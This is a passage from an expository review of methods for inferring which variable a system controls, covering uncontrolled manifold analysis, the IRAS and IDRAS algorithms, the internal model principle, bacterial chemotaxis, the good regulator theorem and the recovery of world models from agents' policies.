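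The researchers had tuned the model's free parameters by hand to match the same variances, so the success of the coordinated laws is fairly weak evidence. The failure of the other two laws despite this tuning is more informative. The simulations give good reason to think that people coordinate their joints when they stand, but they don't show how, since two different forms of coordination fitted the data.

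The recordings also don't show which variable people control. The human and simulated data both had high ratios for the position of the head, the tilt of the trunk and the position of the centre of mass. In the simulation, we know that the controller sensed the head's movement and the trunk's tilt. It didn't measure the position of the centre of mass, although it did direct its corrections of the trunk so as not to disturb that position. An analyst who tested only the centre of mass would have found a high ratio and might have wrongly concluded that the controller was monitoring it.

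### The choice of coordinates

The ratio depends on the units the analyst chooses. Suppose the second finger is twice as strong as the first, and the analyst allows for this by measuring its force in units of 2 newtons. The four trials become (2, −1), (−2, 1), (0.5, 0.25) and (−0.5, −0.25). The ratio rises from 16 to about 25.6, although the forces are the same. This happens because changing the scale of one axis changes which directions are at right angles, and the method uses right angles to separate the two kinds of variance.

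Sternad and colleagues showed that the effect can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. They simulated 500 attempts to place the hand on a line by moving the shoulder and elbow, with the hand positions scattered equally in all directions around the line. They then described the same attempts in two common ways. When they measured the forearm's angle against a fixed direction, the variance that kept the hand on the line was 101.6 per cent of the variance that moved it off, which suggests no control. Measuring the forearm's angle against the upper arm instead gave 227.0 per cent.

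The problem arises even without arbitrary rescaling, since both of these descriptions use ordinary joint angles in their natural units. We also don't know how the nervous system represents a joint's position. Sternad and colleagues suggest that it might, for instance, scale each joint by its range of motion. They propose judging variation by its effect on the result, here the hand's distance from the line. Two of their three measures were then the same in both descriptions, but the third, how much the joints' covariation helps, changed from 0.08 to 4.25 millimetres, so their proposal only reduces the problem.

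### The same geometry from different processes

Even if everyone agreed on the coordinates, we could infer little from the ratio about the process that produced it. Mangalam and Stergiou (2026), in *Same geometry, different dynamics*, simulated a three-joint arm holding a posture, with 200 trials for each of several kinds of variation. In white noise, each deviation is independent of the last. In pink noise, deviations persist, so a joint that is bent too far at one moment will probably still be bent too far at the next. The average ratio was 8.50 for white noise and 8.72 for pink, but the two were easy to tell apart by their timing. The correlation between successive deviations, measured in the direction that leaves the hand in place, averaged 0.00 for white noise and 0.45 for pink, and the values from the two sets of trials hardly overlapped.

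The standard analysis compares different trials at the same moment and then averages over all the moments, so reordering the moments would not change the result. Mangalam and Stergiou conclude that active feedback, passive mechanics and filtered noise could all produce the same ratio. Their simulation contained no controller, yet it produced ratios above 8 just by generating more random variation in the direction that leaves the hand in place.

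Timing may also help distinguish active control from passive mechanics. Passive stiffness and damping return a limb to its resting position at a rate set by the limb's physical properties, whereas active corrections typically take 100 to 200 milliseconds and can change with the task. If the timing changes when the person receives a different task, active control becomes more likely. However, Mangalam and Stergiou warn that nobody has yet established which patterns of timing correspond to which control processes. Simulating the passive body, as Reimann and Schöner did, can also narrow the possibilities, but it requires a good model of the body.

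### Searching for an unknown combination

Uncontrolled manifold analysis, like Powers's test, requires somebody to propose the variable. *Identifying regulation with adversarial surrogates* (Teichner, Shomar and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm, IRAS, to remove this step. IRAS takes a table of measurements over time and searches for a combination of them that stays nearly constant. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour, IRAS doesn't require the user to know which measurements are the system's actions and which describe its surroundings. This is useful for a living cell, where the two are hard to separate.

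Looking for the steadiest combination would not work, because multiplying every measurement by zero gives a perfectly constant result. IRAS instead compares the recorded data with surrogates, which are artificial data made by shuffling the measurements. Shuffling each measurement separately keeps its range of values but breaks its connection with the others. If the measurements had been compensating for one another, their combination will vary much more after shuffling. The coefficient of regulation expresses this as

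coefficient of regulation = standard deviation in the recorded data ÷ standard deviation in the shuffled data

In the four trials, the deviations of the total finger force are 0, 0, 1 and −1, with a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Each finger's force has a variance of 2.125. Shuffling makes the two forces independent, so their variances add up to 4.25, and the standard deviation of the shuffled total is about 2.06. The coefficient is 0.71 ÷ 2.06, or about 0.34. Other combinations of the same forces give higher coefficients.

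| Combination | Recorded standard deviation | Shuffled standard deviation | Coefficient of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two forces | 0.71 | 2.06 | 0.34 |
| First force plus twice the second | 1.77 | 3.26 | 0.54 |
| First force alone | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| First force minus the second | 2.83 | 2.06 | 1.37 |

The plain total has the lowest coefficient of all the weighted sums of the two forces, so a search would find it without anyone suggesting it. Measuring the second finger's force in different units would not change this, provided the search could adjust the weight to match.

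As the third row shows, a single measurement always has a coefficient of 1, because shuffling it changes only the order of its values. Even the temperature of a room with an excellent thermostat would have a coefficient of 1 on its own. The search could still detect the thermostat if the table included the weather's cooling effect and the heater's warming effect, since these cancel. In Kennaway's simulated loop, where the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the controlled variable, the sum of the output and the disturbance would have a coefficient of about 0.03. The result therefore depends on which variables the analyst records. If the table for the finger task listed one finger's force and the total, instead of both fingers' forces, the total would have a coefficient of 1.

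### The two players

Shuffling can also create combinations that never occur in reality. In the finger example, it can pair a 2-newton deviation in one finger with a 2-newton deviation in the other. A flexible function, such as a neural network, could output 0 for every recorded trial and 1 for this pair. Its coefficient would be 0, a perfect score, although the network has learned only that one pair is missing from the recordings. The pair may be missing because the person controls the total, or because the sensors can't register so much force.

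IRAS deals with such artefacts by alternating between two steps, described as competing players. The combination player adjusts the combination to make the coefficient as low as possible. The shuffle player then weights each surrogate by how often its value of the current combination occurs in the recordings, divided by how often that value occurs in the surrogates. This gives the combination the same distribution of values in both. In the example, the value 1 never occurs in the recordings, so the missing pair gets a weight of zero and the network can no longer exploit it.

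After this step, the current combination always has a coefficient of 1, and the combination player has to look for a better combination. The two players continue until the combination player can't find one. The shuffle player may also drive the search away from a correct answer. Teichner, Meir and Margaliot (2024), in *Analysis of the Identifying Regulation with Adversarial Surrogates Algorithm*, worked out when this happens for the simple case of weighted sums and normally distributed data. They used a ratio of variances, which is the square of the coefficient above, and started from surrogates that vary equally in every direction.

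The finger example shows how their argument works, if we treat its variances as those of a normal distribution. The recorded variance is 0.25 in the direction of the total and 4 in the direction of the difference between the fingers. Suppose the surrogates start with a variance of 1 in both directions and the search begins with the wrong answer, the difference.

1. The shuffle player stretches the surrogates until the difference has a variance of 4, as in the recordings. The direction of the total keeps its variance of 1.
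2. The difference now has a ratio of 4 ÷ 4 = 1, while the total has a ratio of 0.25 ÷ 1 = 0.25. The combination player switches to the total.
3. The shuffle player returns to the original surrogates and shrinks them until the total has a variance of 0.25. The difference has a variance of 1 again.
4. The total now has a ratio of 1, but the difference has a ratio of 4 ÷ 1 = 4. No other combination does better than the total, so the search stops there.

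The result depends on the starting surrogates. If their variance had been 5, the difference would have had a ratio of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 in the last step, and the search would have moved away from the correct combination. In general, the correct combination is stable only if the starting surrogates vary less than the recordings do in the unregulated directions.

The analysis also covers searches that start close to the right answer. In this example, each round multiplies a small error by −0.25, so it soon disappears. For the error to shrink this way, the starting variance should be above 0.25 and below 2.125, the midpoint between the two recorded variances. These guarantees apply only to small errors in certain directions, and they don't extend to the neural networks that IRAS can use to represent more complicated combinations.

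Most of the evidence that IRAS works therefore comes from tests on systems whose regulated or constant quantity is already known. The 2023 study used four artificial data sets and one natural one. Teichner and colleagues list successes on a model of interacting proteins, an ecological model, a mechanical system, and a psychophysical experiment in which an engineered controller regulated a stimulus. The psychophysical experiment is perhaps the most convincing, because the system was real and the researchers knew the controller's target.

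### Moving set points

IRAS looks for a combination of measurements that stays near one fixed value, so it can fail when the set point moves. *Identifying dynamic regulation with machine learning using adversarial surrogates* (Teichner, Brenner and Meir, 2025) presents an extension for this case, called IDRAS. One neural network calculates a combination of the measurements, and another predicts the combination's next value from its recent values. The value may change over time as long as it does so predictably.

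To create surrogates, IDRAS keeps a stretch of the recording but replaces its last set of measurements with one from a random time. It then searches for a combination whose prediction error is much smaller in the real sequence than in the altered one. This can also produce artefacts, because a person's heart rate can change only so much in a second, and a random replacement may imply an impossible jump. *Identifying Dynamic Regulation with Adversarial Surrogates* (Teichner, Brenner and Meir, 2023), an earlier version of the work, gives the more extreme example of a quantity that wanders at random in tiny steps. Its next value is easy to predict, but its value at a random time may be far away, and the longer the recording, the further away it tends to be. Naive shuffling would therefore make this quantity look almost perfectly regulated although nothing controls it. As in IRAS, a shuffle player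 is meant to prevent this by reweighting the surrogates until their prediction errors have the same distribution as the real ones.

The first test was a simulated cell that produces two proteins from the same messenger RNA, a molecule that carries the instructions for making them. The total amount of the two proteins suppresses production of the RNA, so when one protein becomes more plentiful, the cell makes less of both. The set point for the total swung up and down by half of its average value. IRAS did not reach a stable answer, and its output had a correlation of only 0.21 with the true total, compared with 0.99 for IDRAS. The variance of the prediction error was 0.14 of the variance of the combination, so IDRAS also predicted most of the set point's movement. However, the loop in this test was strong, with a gain of about −107 calculated from the values in the 2023 version, so the test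 provides little evidence about weak control.

The second test simulated bacteria that divide at a threshold size, which drifts over many generations. Biologists have considered whether bacteria divide based on their size, the size added since birth, or the time since birth. A common way to choose between these rules is to check whether the quantity at division correlates with its value at birth, but this can give the wrong answer when the threshold drifts. IDRAS received only the size at birth, the growth rate and the time between divisions, so it had to compute the size at division from these. Its output had a correlation of 0.97 with size at division, 0.74 with added size and 0.1 with elapsed time. The prediction error was 0.23, close to the 0.25 the researchers expected from the threshold's random drift alone.

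IRAS reached a correlation of 0.614 on the same data. It failed because its output mixed the size at division with the size at birth. A newborn cell is about half the size at which its parent divided, and the threshold changes little in one generation, so the size at division minus twice the size at birth is always close to zero. IRAS had found a combination that was nearly constant, but no part of the simulated cell was regulating it.

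IDRAS can't detect a fixed set point, so an analyst would have to run IRAS as well. If a combination only fluctuates around one value, its next value is no easier to predict than its value at a random time, and the shuffled data gives no contrast. Both tests used simulated data with just two or three well-chosen measurements, and nobody has proved that IDRAS converges. With real data, the output is a neural network without a formula, and somebody has to work out what it represents. In the bacterial test, the researchers could compare it with three known hypotheses. An observer who had never thought of size as a trigger for division would have had to study how the output changes with each input, or use software that searches for a matching equation.

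### Conserved quantities

An example accompanying the 2024 analysis of IRAS reveals a deeper problem. It models ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, moving around a ring-shaped strand of messenger RNA. The model divides the ring into five sites and records how densely ribosomes occupy each one. IRAS received 2,000 noisy samples and started with unequal site weights, from −0.12 to 0.76. After two rounds, all five weights were between 0.44 and 0.46, correctly showing that the total number of ribosomes stays the same.

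Yet nothing regulates this total. It is constant because the ribosomes in the model can't enter or leave the ring, so each one that leaves a site arrives at the next. Similarly, as a frictionless pendulum rises, it loses exactly as much kinetic energy as it gains in potential energy. The parts of a conserved quantity compensate for one another perfectly, and shuffling destroys this compensation just as it would in a feedback loop. Conserved and regulated quantities therefore both have a low coefficient of regulation. The IRAS paper describes this as an additional use of the algorithm, since physicists also want to find conserved quantities, but it is a drawback for anyone looking for objectives.

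Any exact relation between measurements can have the same effect. The 2023 version of IDRAS found the formula for the electric field of a spinning dipole from data that the researchers had generated with that formula. The delivery robot from earlier might log its remaining battery charge and the energy it has used since it was last charged. The two always add up to a full battery, so the sum would look perfectly regulated even if the battery were nearly empty. A computer system can log thousands of quantities, many of them calculated from one another, so an automated search of its logs would probably find many such relations before it found an objective.

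Recordings of several runs can help distinguish a regulated variable from a conserved quantity. A conserved quantity keeps its starting value, so it usually differs from run to run, while a system with a fixed set point brings its variable back to the same value from different starting points. But this comparison can mislead in both directions. Two healthy people may have different set points, and a pendulum with friction always comes to rest at the bottom although nothing controls it. Teichner and colleagues add that in a large system with many interacting parts, a stable value may emerge without any single mechanism maintaining it.

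A more reliable test is to add to the quantity and see what happens. The total on the ribosome ring starts at 3.45, out of a maximum of 5 when every site is full. Adding ribosomes worth 0.2 would raise the total to 3.65, and it would stay there. But if extra protein were added to the simulated cell, the protein total would return to its set point.

Even this return isn't conclusive, because proteins break down over time. If the feedback were cut and the RNA held constant, the cell would still lose the extra protein and return to its former total. A steady addition is more informative than a single one, and the experimenter should compare the results with the feedback intact and with it cut.

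| System | After a single addition | During a steady addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes on a ring | The total stays at its new value | The total rises until the ring is full |
| Proteins with the feedback cut | The total returns as the extra protein breaks down | The total settles at a clearly higher value |
| Proteins with the feedback intact | The total returns | The total stays close to its set point because the cell makes less protein |

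The last two rows can differ greatly. With the values in the 2023 version and a constant set point, a steady addition would raise the total by 10 per cent if the feedback were cut, but by only about 0.1 per cent if it were intact.

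## Must a system that holds a variable steady contain a model of what disturbs it?

The methods so far treat the system as a closed box. Someone who can look inside, as is often possible with a neural network, could search for the part that controls the variable. Control theory suggests what to search for. In the 1970s, Francis and Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. Roughly, a controller can cancel a type of disturbance exactly, and keep doing so when its components change a little, only if it senses the error and contains a part that can generate signals of the same type.

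### Cancelling a constant disturbance

A loop whose output is proportional to the error always leaves some error, as the simple loop did, because its output would be zero if the error were zero.

Suppose a controller has to bring the error to exactly zero for any constant disturbance, whatever its size. As before, q = o + d, and let e = r − q be the error. When e = 0,

o = r − d

An unheated room might be at 14 degrees with the window closed and at 8 with it open. To keep the room at 20 degrees, the heater must add 6 degrees with the window closed and 12 with it open. Yet the controller's input is the same in both cases, an error of zero. The difference in output must therefore come from a stored quantity, z, that can rest at any value while the error is zero:

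dz/dt = 0 when e = 0

The stored quantity must also change when there is an error, or it would never reach the right value. The simplest rule that meets both conditions is

dz/dt = ke

Kennaway's integrating controller follows this rule. Its integrator keeps a running total, z, of the error. A constant disturbance obeys dd/dt = 0, and z obeys the same equation, dz/dt = 0, once the error is zero. The controller contains a "model" of the disturbance only in this sense, and it doesn't need to represent the disturbance's cause, such as a window or the weather.

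To check that the rule works, let o = z. With r and d constant, the error changes only because the output does, so de/dt = −ke and the error shrinks exponentially. If k is 0.5 per minute and opening the window immediately cools the room by 6 degrees, the error falls to 2.2 degrees after two minutes and 0.04 after ten.

A controller without feedback could also get the temperature right, by measuring the cold air coming in and calculating that the heater should add 12 degrees. But if the heater lost a tenth of its power, it would add only 10.8 degrees and the room would stay at 18.8. The integrator would keep accumulating the error until the room was back at 20. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) reports that feedback alone needs a high gain to make the final error small, whereas feedback with an internal model removes the error entirely at a moderate gain.

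### Disturbances that change over time

An integrator models only constant disturbances. If the weather cools the room by a further 0.1 degrees every minute, an integrator with a k of 0.5 leaves a steady error of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 degrees. Cancelling the drift exactly requires a second integrator, which in effect stores the drift's rate.

Now let the disturbance be a sine wave of known frequency ω but unknown size and timing, such as the rolling of a ship. To cancel it, the controller must produce the opposite wave while its input is zero. An integrator with no input stays constant, so it can't do this. The controller needs a part that continues to oscillate unaided, obeying

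d²z/dt² = −ω²z when e = 0

Every sine wave of frequency ω satisfies this equation, whatever its amplitude and phase. The error has to adjust the oscillation until it matches the disturbance. Adding k·de/dt to the right-hand side is one way to do this.

| Controller | Constant disturbance | Disturbance growing at rate v | Sine wave of frequency ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, with gain G | 1 ÷ (1 + G) of it remains | The error keeps growing | 1 ÷ (1 + G) of it remains |
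| Integrator | No error | Constant error of v ÷ k | ω ÷ √(ω² + k²) of it remains |
| Oscillator at ω | All of it remains | The error keeps growing | No error |

The oscillator in the bottom row shows how specific an internal model can be. It cancels waves of one frequency perfectly but does not counteract a steady push. Engineers who expect both disturbances would include a part for each.

An observer can sometimes detect the model from outside by suddenly stopping the disturbance. If the disturbance was a regular wave and the model is an oscillator that cancels it, the oscillator keeps running for a while, so the variable, which had been steady, starts to swing at the wave's frequency.

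### Finding the error signal

For an observer who can record a controller's internal signals, the principle suggests a search.

1. Apply several constant disturbances of different sizes, and wait each time for the system to settle.
2. Separate the signals that always return to the same value from those that settle at a different value for each disturbance.
3. Look for pairs in which a signal of the second type changes at a rate proportional to the deviation of a signal of the first type. The deviation is then a candidate for the regulated error, and the signal that accumulates it is a candidate for the integrator.
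4. Add a small constant b to the suspected error signal. The integrator will now settle only when e + b = 0, so the controlled variable should move to r + b and stay there.

The fourth step is important because many pairs of signals pass the first three. The position and velocity of the ball in the bowl are one such pair. In a steady wind, the ball comes to rest a little way up the side, at a position that depends on the wind, and its velocity returns to zero. Its position is the running total of its velocity, and the slope pushes back harder the further the ball has moved. Mathematically, this is integral feedback that holds the velocity at zero. But the ball has no separate error signal that an observer could alter or block, so the earlier distinction between sensing and passive stability is still needed.

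The search can also miss an integrator that lies outside the network being examined. Suppose a neural network has no memory and can only turn a heater's knob slightly up or down. If it turns the knob in proportion to the current error, the knob's position accumulates the error, so the knob acts as the integrator. An analyst who examined only the network would find an error signal that settles at zero and nothing that accumulates it.

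### A bacterium's integrator

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good test case because biologists know the relevant circuit in detail. It swims straight for about a second at a time, then tumbles briefly, which points it in a new direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of an attractant, such as a nutrient, at two points, so it compares concentrations over time. When the concentration rises, the cell tumbles less and tends to keep going. If the concentration then stays at its new level, the tumbling frequency returns to its earlier value within minutes. Biologists call this return adaptation. According to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, the frequency it returns to is the same across more than five orders of magnitude of concentration.

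Active receptors trigger tumbles, and the attractant makes receptors less active. An enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. Barkai and Leibler proposed in 1997 that CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors. In the simplified version that Biocircuits presents, CheR also works at a constant rate, because it always has more receptors to work on than it can handle. If M is the amount of methylation and A the activity, then

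dM/dt = R − B × A ÷ (K + A)

where R is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups, B is the fastest rate at which CheB can remove them, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half that rate. Methylation stops changing only when

A = KR ÷ (B − R)

The attractant concentration does not appear in this formula, so the activity must return to the same value at every concentration. With K = 1, R = 1 and B = 3, the activity is 0.5. If added attractant halves the activity to 0.25, CheB's rate falls from 1 to 0.6 while CheR's stays at 1, so methyl groups accumulate until the activity returns to 0.5. Methylation is thus the integrator of the difference between the two enzymes' rates.

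This depends on CheB acting only on active receptors. If it also acted on inactive ones, the resting activity would depend on the attractant concentration. Adaptation between two particular concentrations could still be exact, but only if the cell had just the right amounts of the enzymes, and it would be inexact at other concentrations.

Barkai and Leibler tested the idea on a more detailed model by randomly changing its parameters thousands of times. Adaptation stayed fairly exact up to a total variation of four or five orders of magnitude, though the time it took varied widely. Total variation is the product of the changes in all the parameters, so tripling each of ten parameters would count as a variation of about 59,000.

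In *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999), Alon, Surette and colleagues then tested the prediction in living cells. They engineered bacteria whose CheR level they could set with a chemical, added a saturating dose of attractant and filmed the tumbling. Biocircuits gives these values, read from the published graphs. A precision of 1 means that tumbling returned exactly to its earlier frequency.

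| CheR level (normal = 1) | Precision of adaptation | Adaptation time (minutes) | Steady tumbling frequency (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.13 | 22.0 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 13.0 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 | 0.82 | 9.0 | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | 0.83 | 4.9 | 0.50 |
| 3.3 | 0.99 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| 5.7 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The adaptation time fell by a factor of 22 and the tumbling frequency more than tripled, but the precision stayed within about 18 per cent of 1 and showed no steady trend. The model predicts this pattern. Raising R changes the value the activity returns to, much like adding a constant to the error signal, but the activity still returns. Biocircuits describes the CheR range as about two orders of magnitude, although the points in the table span only a factor of about 15.

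In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) used control theory to show that the structure of the Barkai–Leibler model contains integral control. They argued that any robust mechanism for perfect adaptation must contain it in some form.

Whether the adaptation is perfect matters here, because a proportional loop with a gain of 5 would leave a sixth of the disturbance (17 per cent). The measurements in the table couldn't distinguish that from an integrator, so the case for the integrator rests largely on the known chemistry. *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis*, by Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues, later reported a loss of precision in cells with a single type of receptor, at attractant concentrations as low as 10 micromolar. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks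 That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in living cells, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for them. A leaky integrator, whose stored total slowly drains away, would produce near-perfect adaptation.

A system can also adapt without feedback. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* gives the example of an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which the input drives the output by one route and suppresses it by another. An observer can distinguish this loop from feedback by disturbing the output directly, for instance with a drug that changes receptor activity. The feed-forward loop doesn't sense its own output, so it would not correct the change.

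Even when an observer identifies an error signal correctly, the system may be controlling that variable only as a means to something else. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the bacterium's integral feedback as a way of measuring how fast the concentration is changing while smoothing out noise. While a disturbance keeps growing, an integrator leaves a constant error, which tells a cell swimming towards food that conditions are improving. On this view, perfect adaptation is a consequence of measuring change reliably. An observer who traced the integrator would correctly conclude that the cell controls its receptor activity, but might not realise that this control helps the cell to find food.

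### The good regulator theorem

The internal model principle is related to a better-known theorem in cybernetics, from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem proves much less than the title claims. It concerns a regulator that sees the state of a system and chooses an action, with the state and the action together determining an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by its entropy. The theorem shows that the simplest of the best regulators always respond to a given state with the same action. Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to actions a model.

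Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the result excludes good regulators that are unnecessarily complex. For example, if two actions work equally well in some state, a regulator that tosses a coin between them regulates as well as any other, but it has no fixed rule.

Calling such a rule a "model" is also generous. If the outcome depends only on the action, the best regulator can take the same action in every state, and its "model" then contains no information about the system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection and doesn't consider a fixed rule to be meaningful evidence of a model. The regulator in the theorem also observes the current state directly, so it doesn't need to store or predict anything, unlike a controller with an integrator.

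### What the internal model principle assumes

The word "model" fits the internal model principle better, because the principle concerns how a controller's state changes over time. Wonham extended it from linear systems to very general systems defined by states and rules for moving between them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind this general version.

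1. The environment produces the disturbances and runs by itself, unaffected by the controller or by the plant, meaning the thing under control.
2. The controller succeeds. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
3. While the system is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its current state and not on what it senses.
4. Once the system has settled on target, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

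The third assumption reflects the idea that a controller driven by error receives no signal when there is no error. Baltieri and colleagues consider it strong, because it fails whenever there is noise and the target allows some margin. A thermostat that keeps a draughty room between 19 and 21 degrees must keep responding to its sensor even when the temperature is within that range.

The fourth assumption is the one Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate in practice. Suppose an electric heater and a gas boiler warm the same room. On a given cold day, any split of the heating between them that supplies the right total keeps the room at 20 degrees. One state of the weather then occurs with many states of the whole system, and the controller's state may reflect the split as well as the weather. Without the fourth assumption, Baltieri and colleagues can still show that the controller models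 the whole settled system, including the plant and the controller itself, but they need the assumption to conclude that it models the environment.

In their definition, a model can be a simplified version of what it models, as long as the two change in step, so even a controller with only one state would qualify. Wonham rules this out by also requiring that the controller's states over time reveal the state of the environment. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation of the abstract theorem on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, suggests reading this requirement as a rule about how to describe the environment. If two situations never differ in their effect on the controller, the observer should count them as one. The model then covers only the distinctions that affect the controller, which could be a small part of what an outsider would call the environment.

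### When the model is trivial

Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that applies to every good regulator. The observer first chooses a set of good states, which may concern the agent, its environment or both. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good combined states of agent and environment that the system never leaves once inside. The observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can occur together with that agent state.

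Suppose a room warms by 1 degree per step when its heater is on and cools by 1 degree per step when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19. The system then cycles through four states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. "On" therefore corresponds to the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" to the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

These beliefs change in a reasonable way. A person who thought the room was at 19 or 20, and knew the heater was on, would next expect 20 or 21. After a reading of 21, the person would know which it was. The thermostat then switches to "off", which corresponds to the belief "20 or 21". This belief is less precise than the person's but consistent with it, and the theorem allows an agent to forget.

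The theorem holds without the special assumptions behind the internal model principle, but it proves less about what is inside the agent. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so only a single, unchanging belief can be attributed to it under the theorem, however complicated its environment is. At the other extreme, the theorem also covers a detective who gradually rules out suspects and whose beliefs have to follow the evidence. Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure the difference between the two.

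A bigger problem for finding objectives is that the observer has to specify which states are good. The thermostat also counts as a good regulator if the observer calls every temperature from 0 to 100 degrees good, because the same four states all lie in that range. The observer therefore can't use the theorem to determine which of these ranges, if any, is the thermostat's objective.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

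Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prove a more substantial result about agents that can pursue many goals. An observer can estimate a world model, meaning the probability of each possible result of each action in each state, just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. The agent is a policy that receives a goal and the history so far. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent, and that every state is reachable from every other.

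The delivery robot can illustrate the procedure. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a lift arrives within a minute of a call. The observer offers the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- turn left first, and then have the lift arrive promptly on at most k of the next 20 calls;
- turn right first, and then have it arrive promptly on more than k of them.

A competent robot chooses the more likely option. If the true probability is 0.35, the chance of at most 6 prompt arrivals is 0.42 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.60. The robot therefore turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 up. The observer sees the switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35.

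The estimate improves as the agent becomes able to handle longer goals. If p is the true probability, n the greatest number of consecutive subgoals the agent can handle and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible policy, then

error ≤ √[2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for n = 51 and 0.053 for n = 201. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. With p = 0.01 and n = 51, the bound is 0.021, which is larger than p, so the agent may contain no information about the event.

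Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For every goal length, these agents failed completely on some goals, so the researchers could infer nothing about them from the guarantee above. The average error was still low, and it fell as goals got longer, at about the rate the theory predicts. This is encouraging for using the procedure on real agents, which are rarely competent at everything, though a 20-state environment is very small.

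The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals may reveal nothing about the probabilities. If the goal is for the lift to arrive next, the robot only has to choose the action that makes this most likely, which it can do without estimating how likely it is.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly random policies and to environments the agent can't fully observe. For random policies, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent with a higher failure rate could choose between left and right by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

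Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most 6 prompt arrivals in 20 calls" covers 60,460 sequences of prompt and late arrivals, while each of Cifuentes's goals offers a choice between just two sequences. For example, the observer might ask the robot to choose between one prompt arrival and several late ones in a row. If the true probability of a prompt arrival is 0.35, the probability of two late arrivals in a row is 0.42 and of three is 0.27. The robot would therefore choose two late arrivals over one prompt arrival, but one prompt arrival over three late ones. These two choices show that the probability of a prompt arrival lies between 0.318 and 0.382.

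Cifuentes acknowledges that the extension to partial observation requires goals to refer to the true states of the environment, including those the agent can't distinguish. An agent whose sensors always show the same thing could pursue such a goal by choosing left or right and then moving at random, since it has no deadline and will eventually visit every state. Only its first choice requires any knowledge of the world, and it might achieve the goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, the agent might not need to know the underlying probabilities at all.

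### From a model to an objective

Richens and colleagues relate an agent's policy, goal and world model, where knowing any two helps determine the third. Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Their own procedure recovers a world model from a policy and its goals.

An observer who knows only a system's policy doesn't know its goal or its world model. If the delivery robot takes a long corridor instead of a short one, it may want to pass the charging point, or it may wrongly expect the short corridor to be blocked. An observer who knew what the robot expected could infer what it wanted, and vice versa. Even then, one example is often not enough. Inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward only from behaviour in several environments, and recovering the world model requires behaviour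 under several goals.

An observer might be able to work around the triangle if the policy follows instructions. They could first recover the policy's world model by giving it known goals, then use that model to interpret what it does without instructions. But the first step assumes the policy pursues the goals it receives. If turning left also brought the robot closer to a charging point it preferred, it might switch to the left before k reached 7, and the observer would underestimate how often the lift came promptly.

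How the world works can also differ from how the agent expects it to work. The basic theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. Inferring a mistaken agent's goal requires the probabilities the agent expects. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers these if the agent acts competently by the standards of its own model, but an observer would have to establish that competence separately.

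Finding a world model in a network, by this procedure or by examining its internal activity, would show that the network has information it could use to plan. Richens and colleagues say their theorem does not prove that the agent plans with that information. They also note that an accurate world model can support any well-defined objective. For example, a robot that delivers parcels and one that hides them could use the same map of a building. The lack of a world model would not show that a network has no objective either, since a thermostat works without one and so can an agent with only immediate goals.

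A narrow model probably reveals more about an objective than a broad one. If a network steadies a platform on a ship by exactly cancelling the effect of waves at one frequency, the principle implies that the loop contains an oscillator at that frequency, and the signal that adjusts the oscillator would point to the platform's tilt as the controlled variable. A network that could also predict the weather and the crew's behavior would be more capable, but its model would be much less help to an observer trying to identify its objective.

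## What does a system's power to influence a variable say about its aims?

A system can't control a variable that its actions don't affect. An observer could therefore shorten a long list of candidate variables by measuring what the system's actions can affect. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed such a measure in *Empowerment*. They defined empowerment as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to its later sensor readings.

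### From actions to sensor readings

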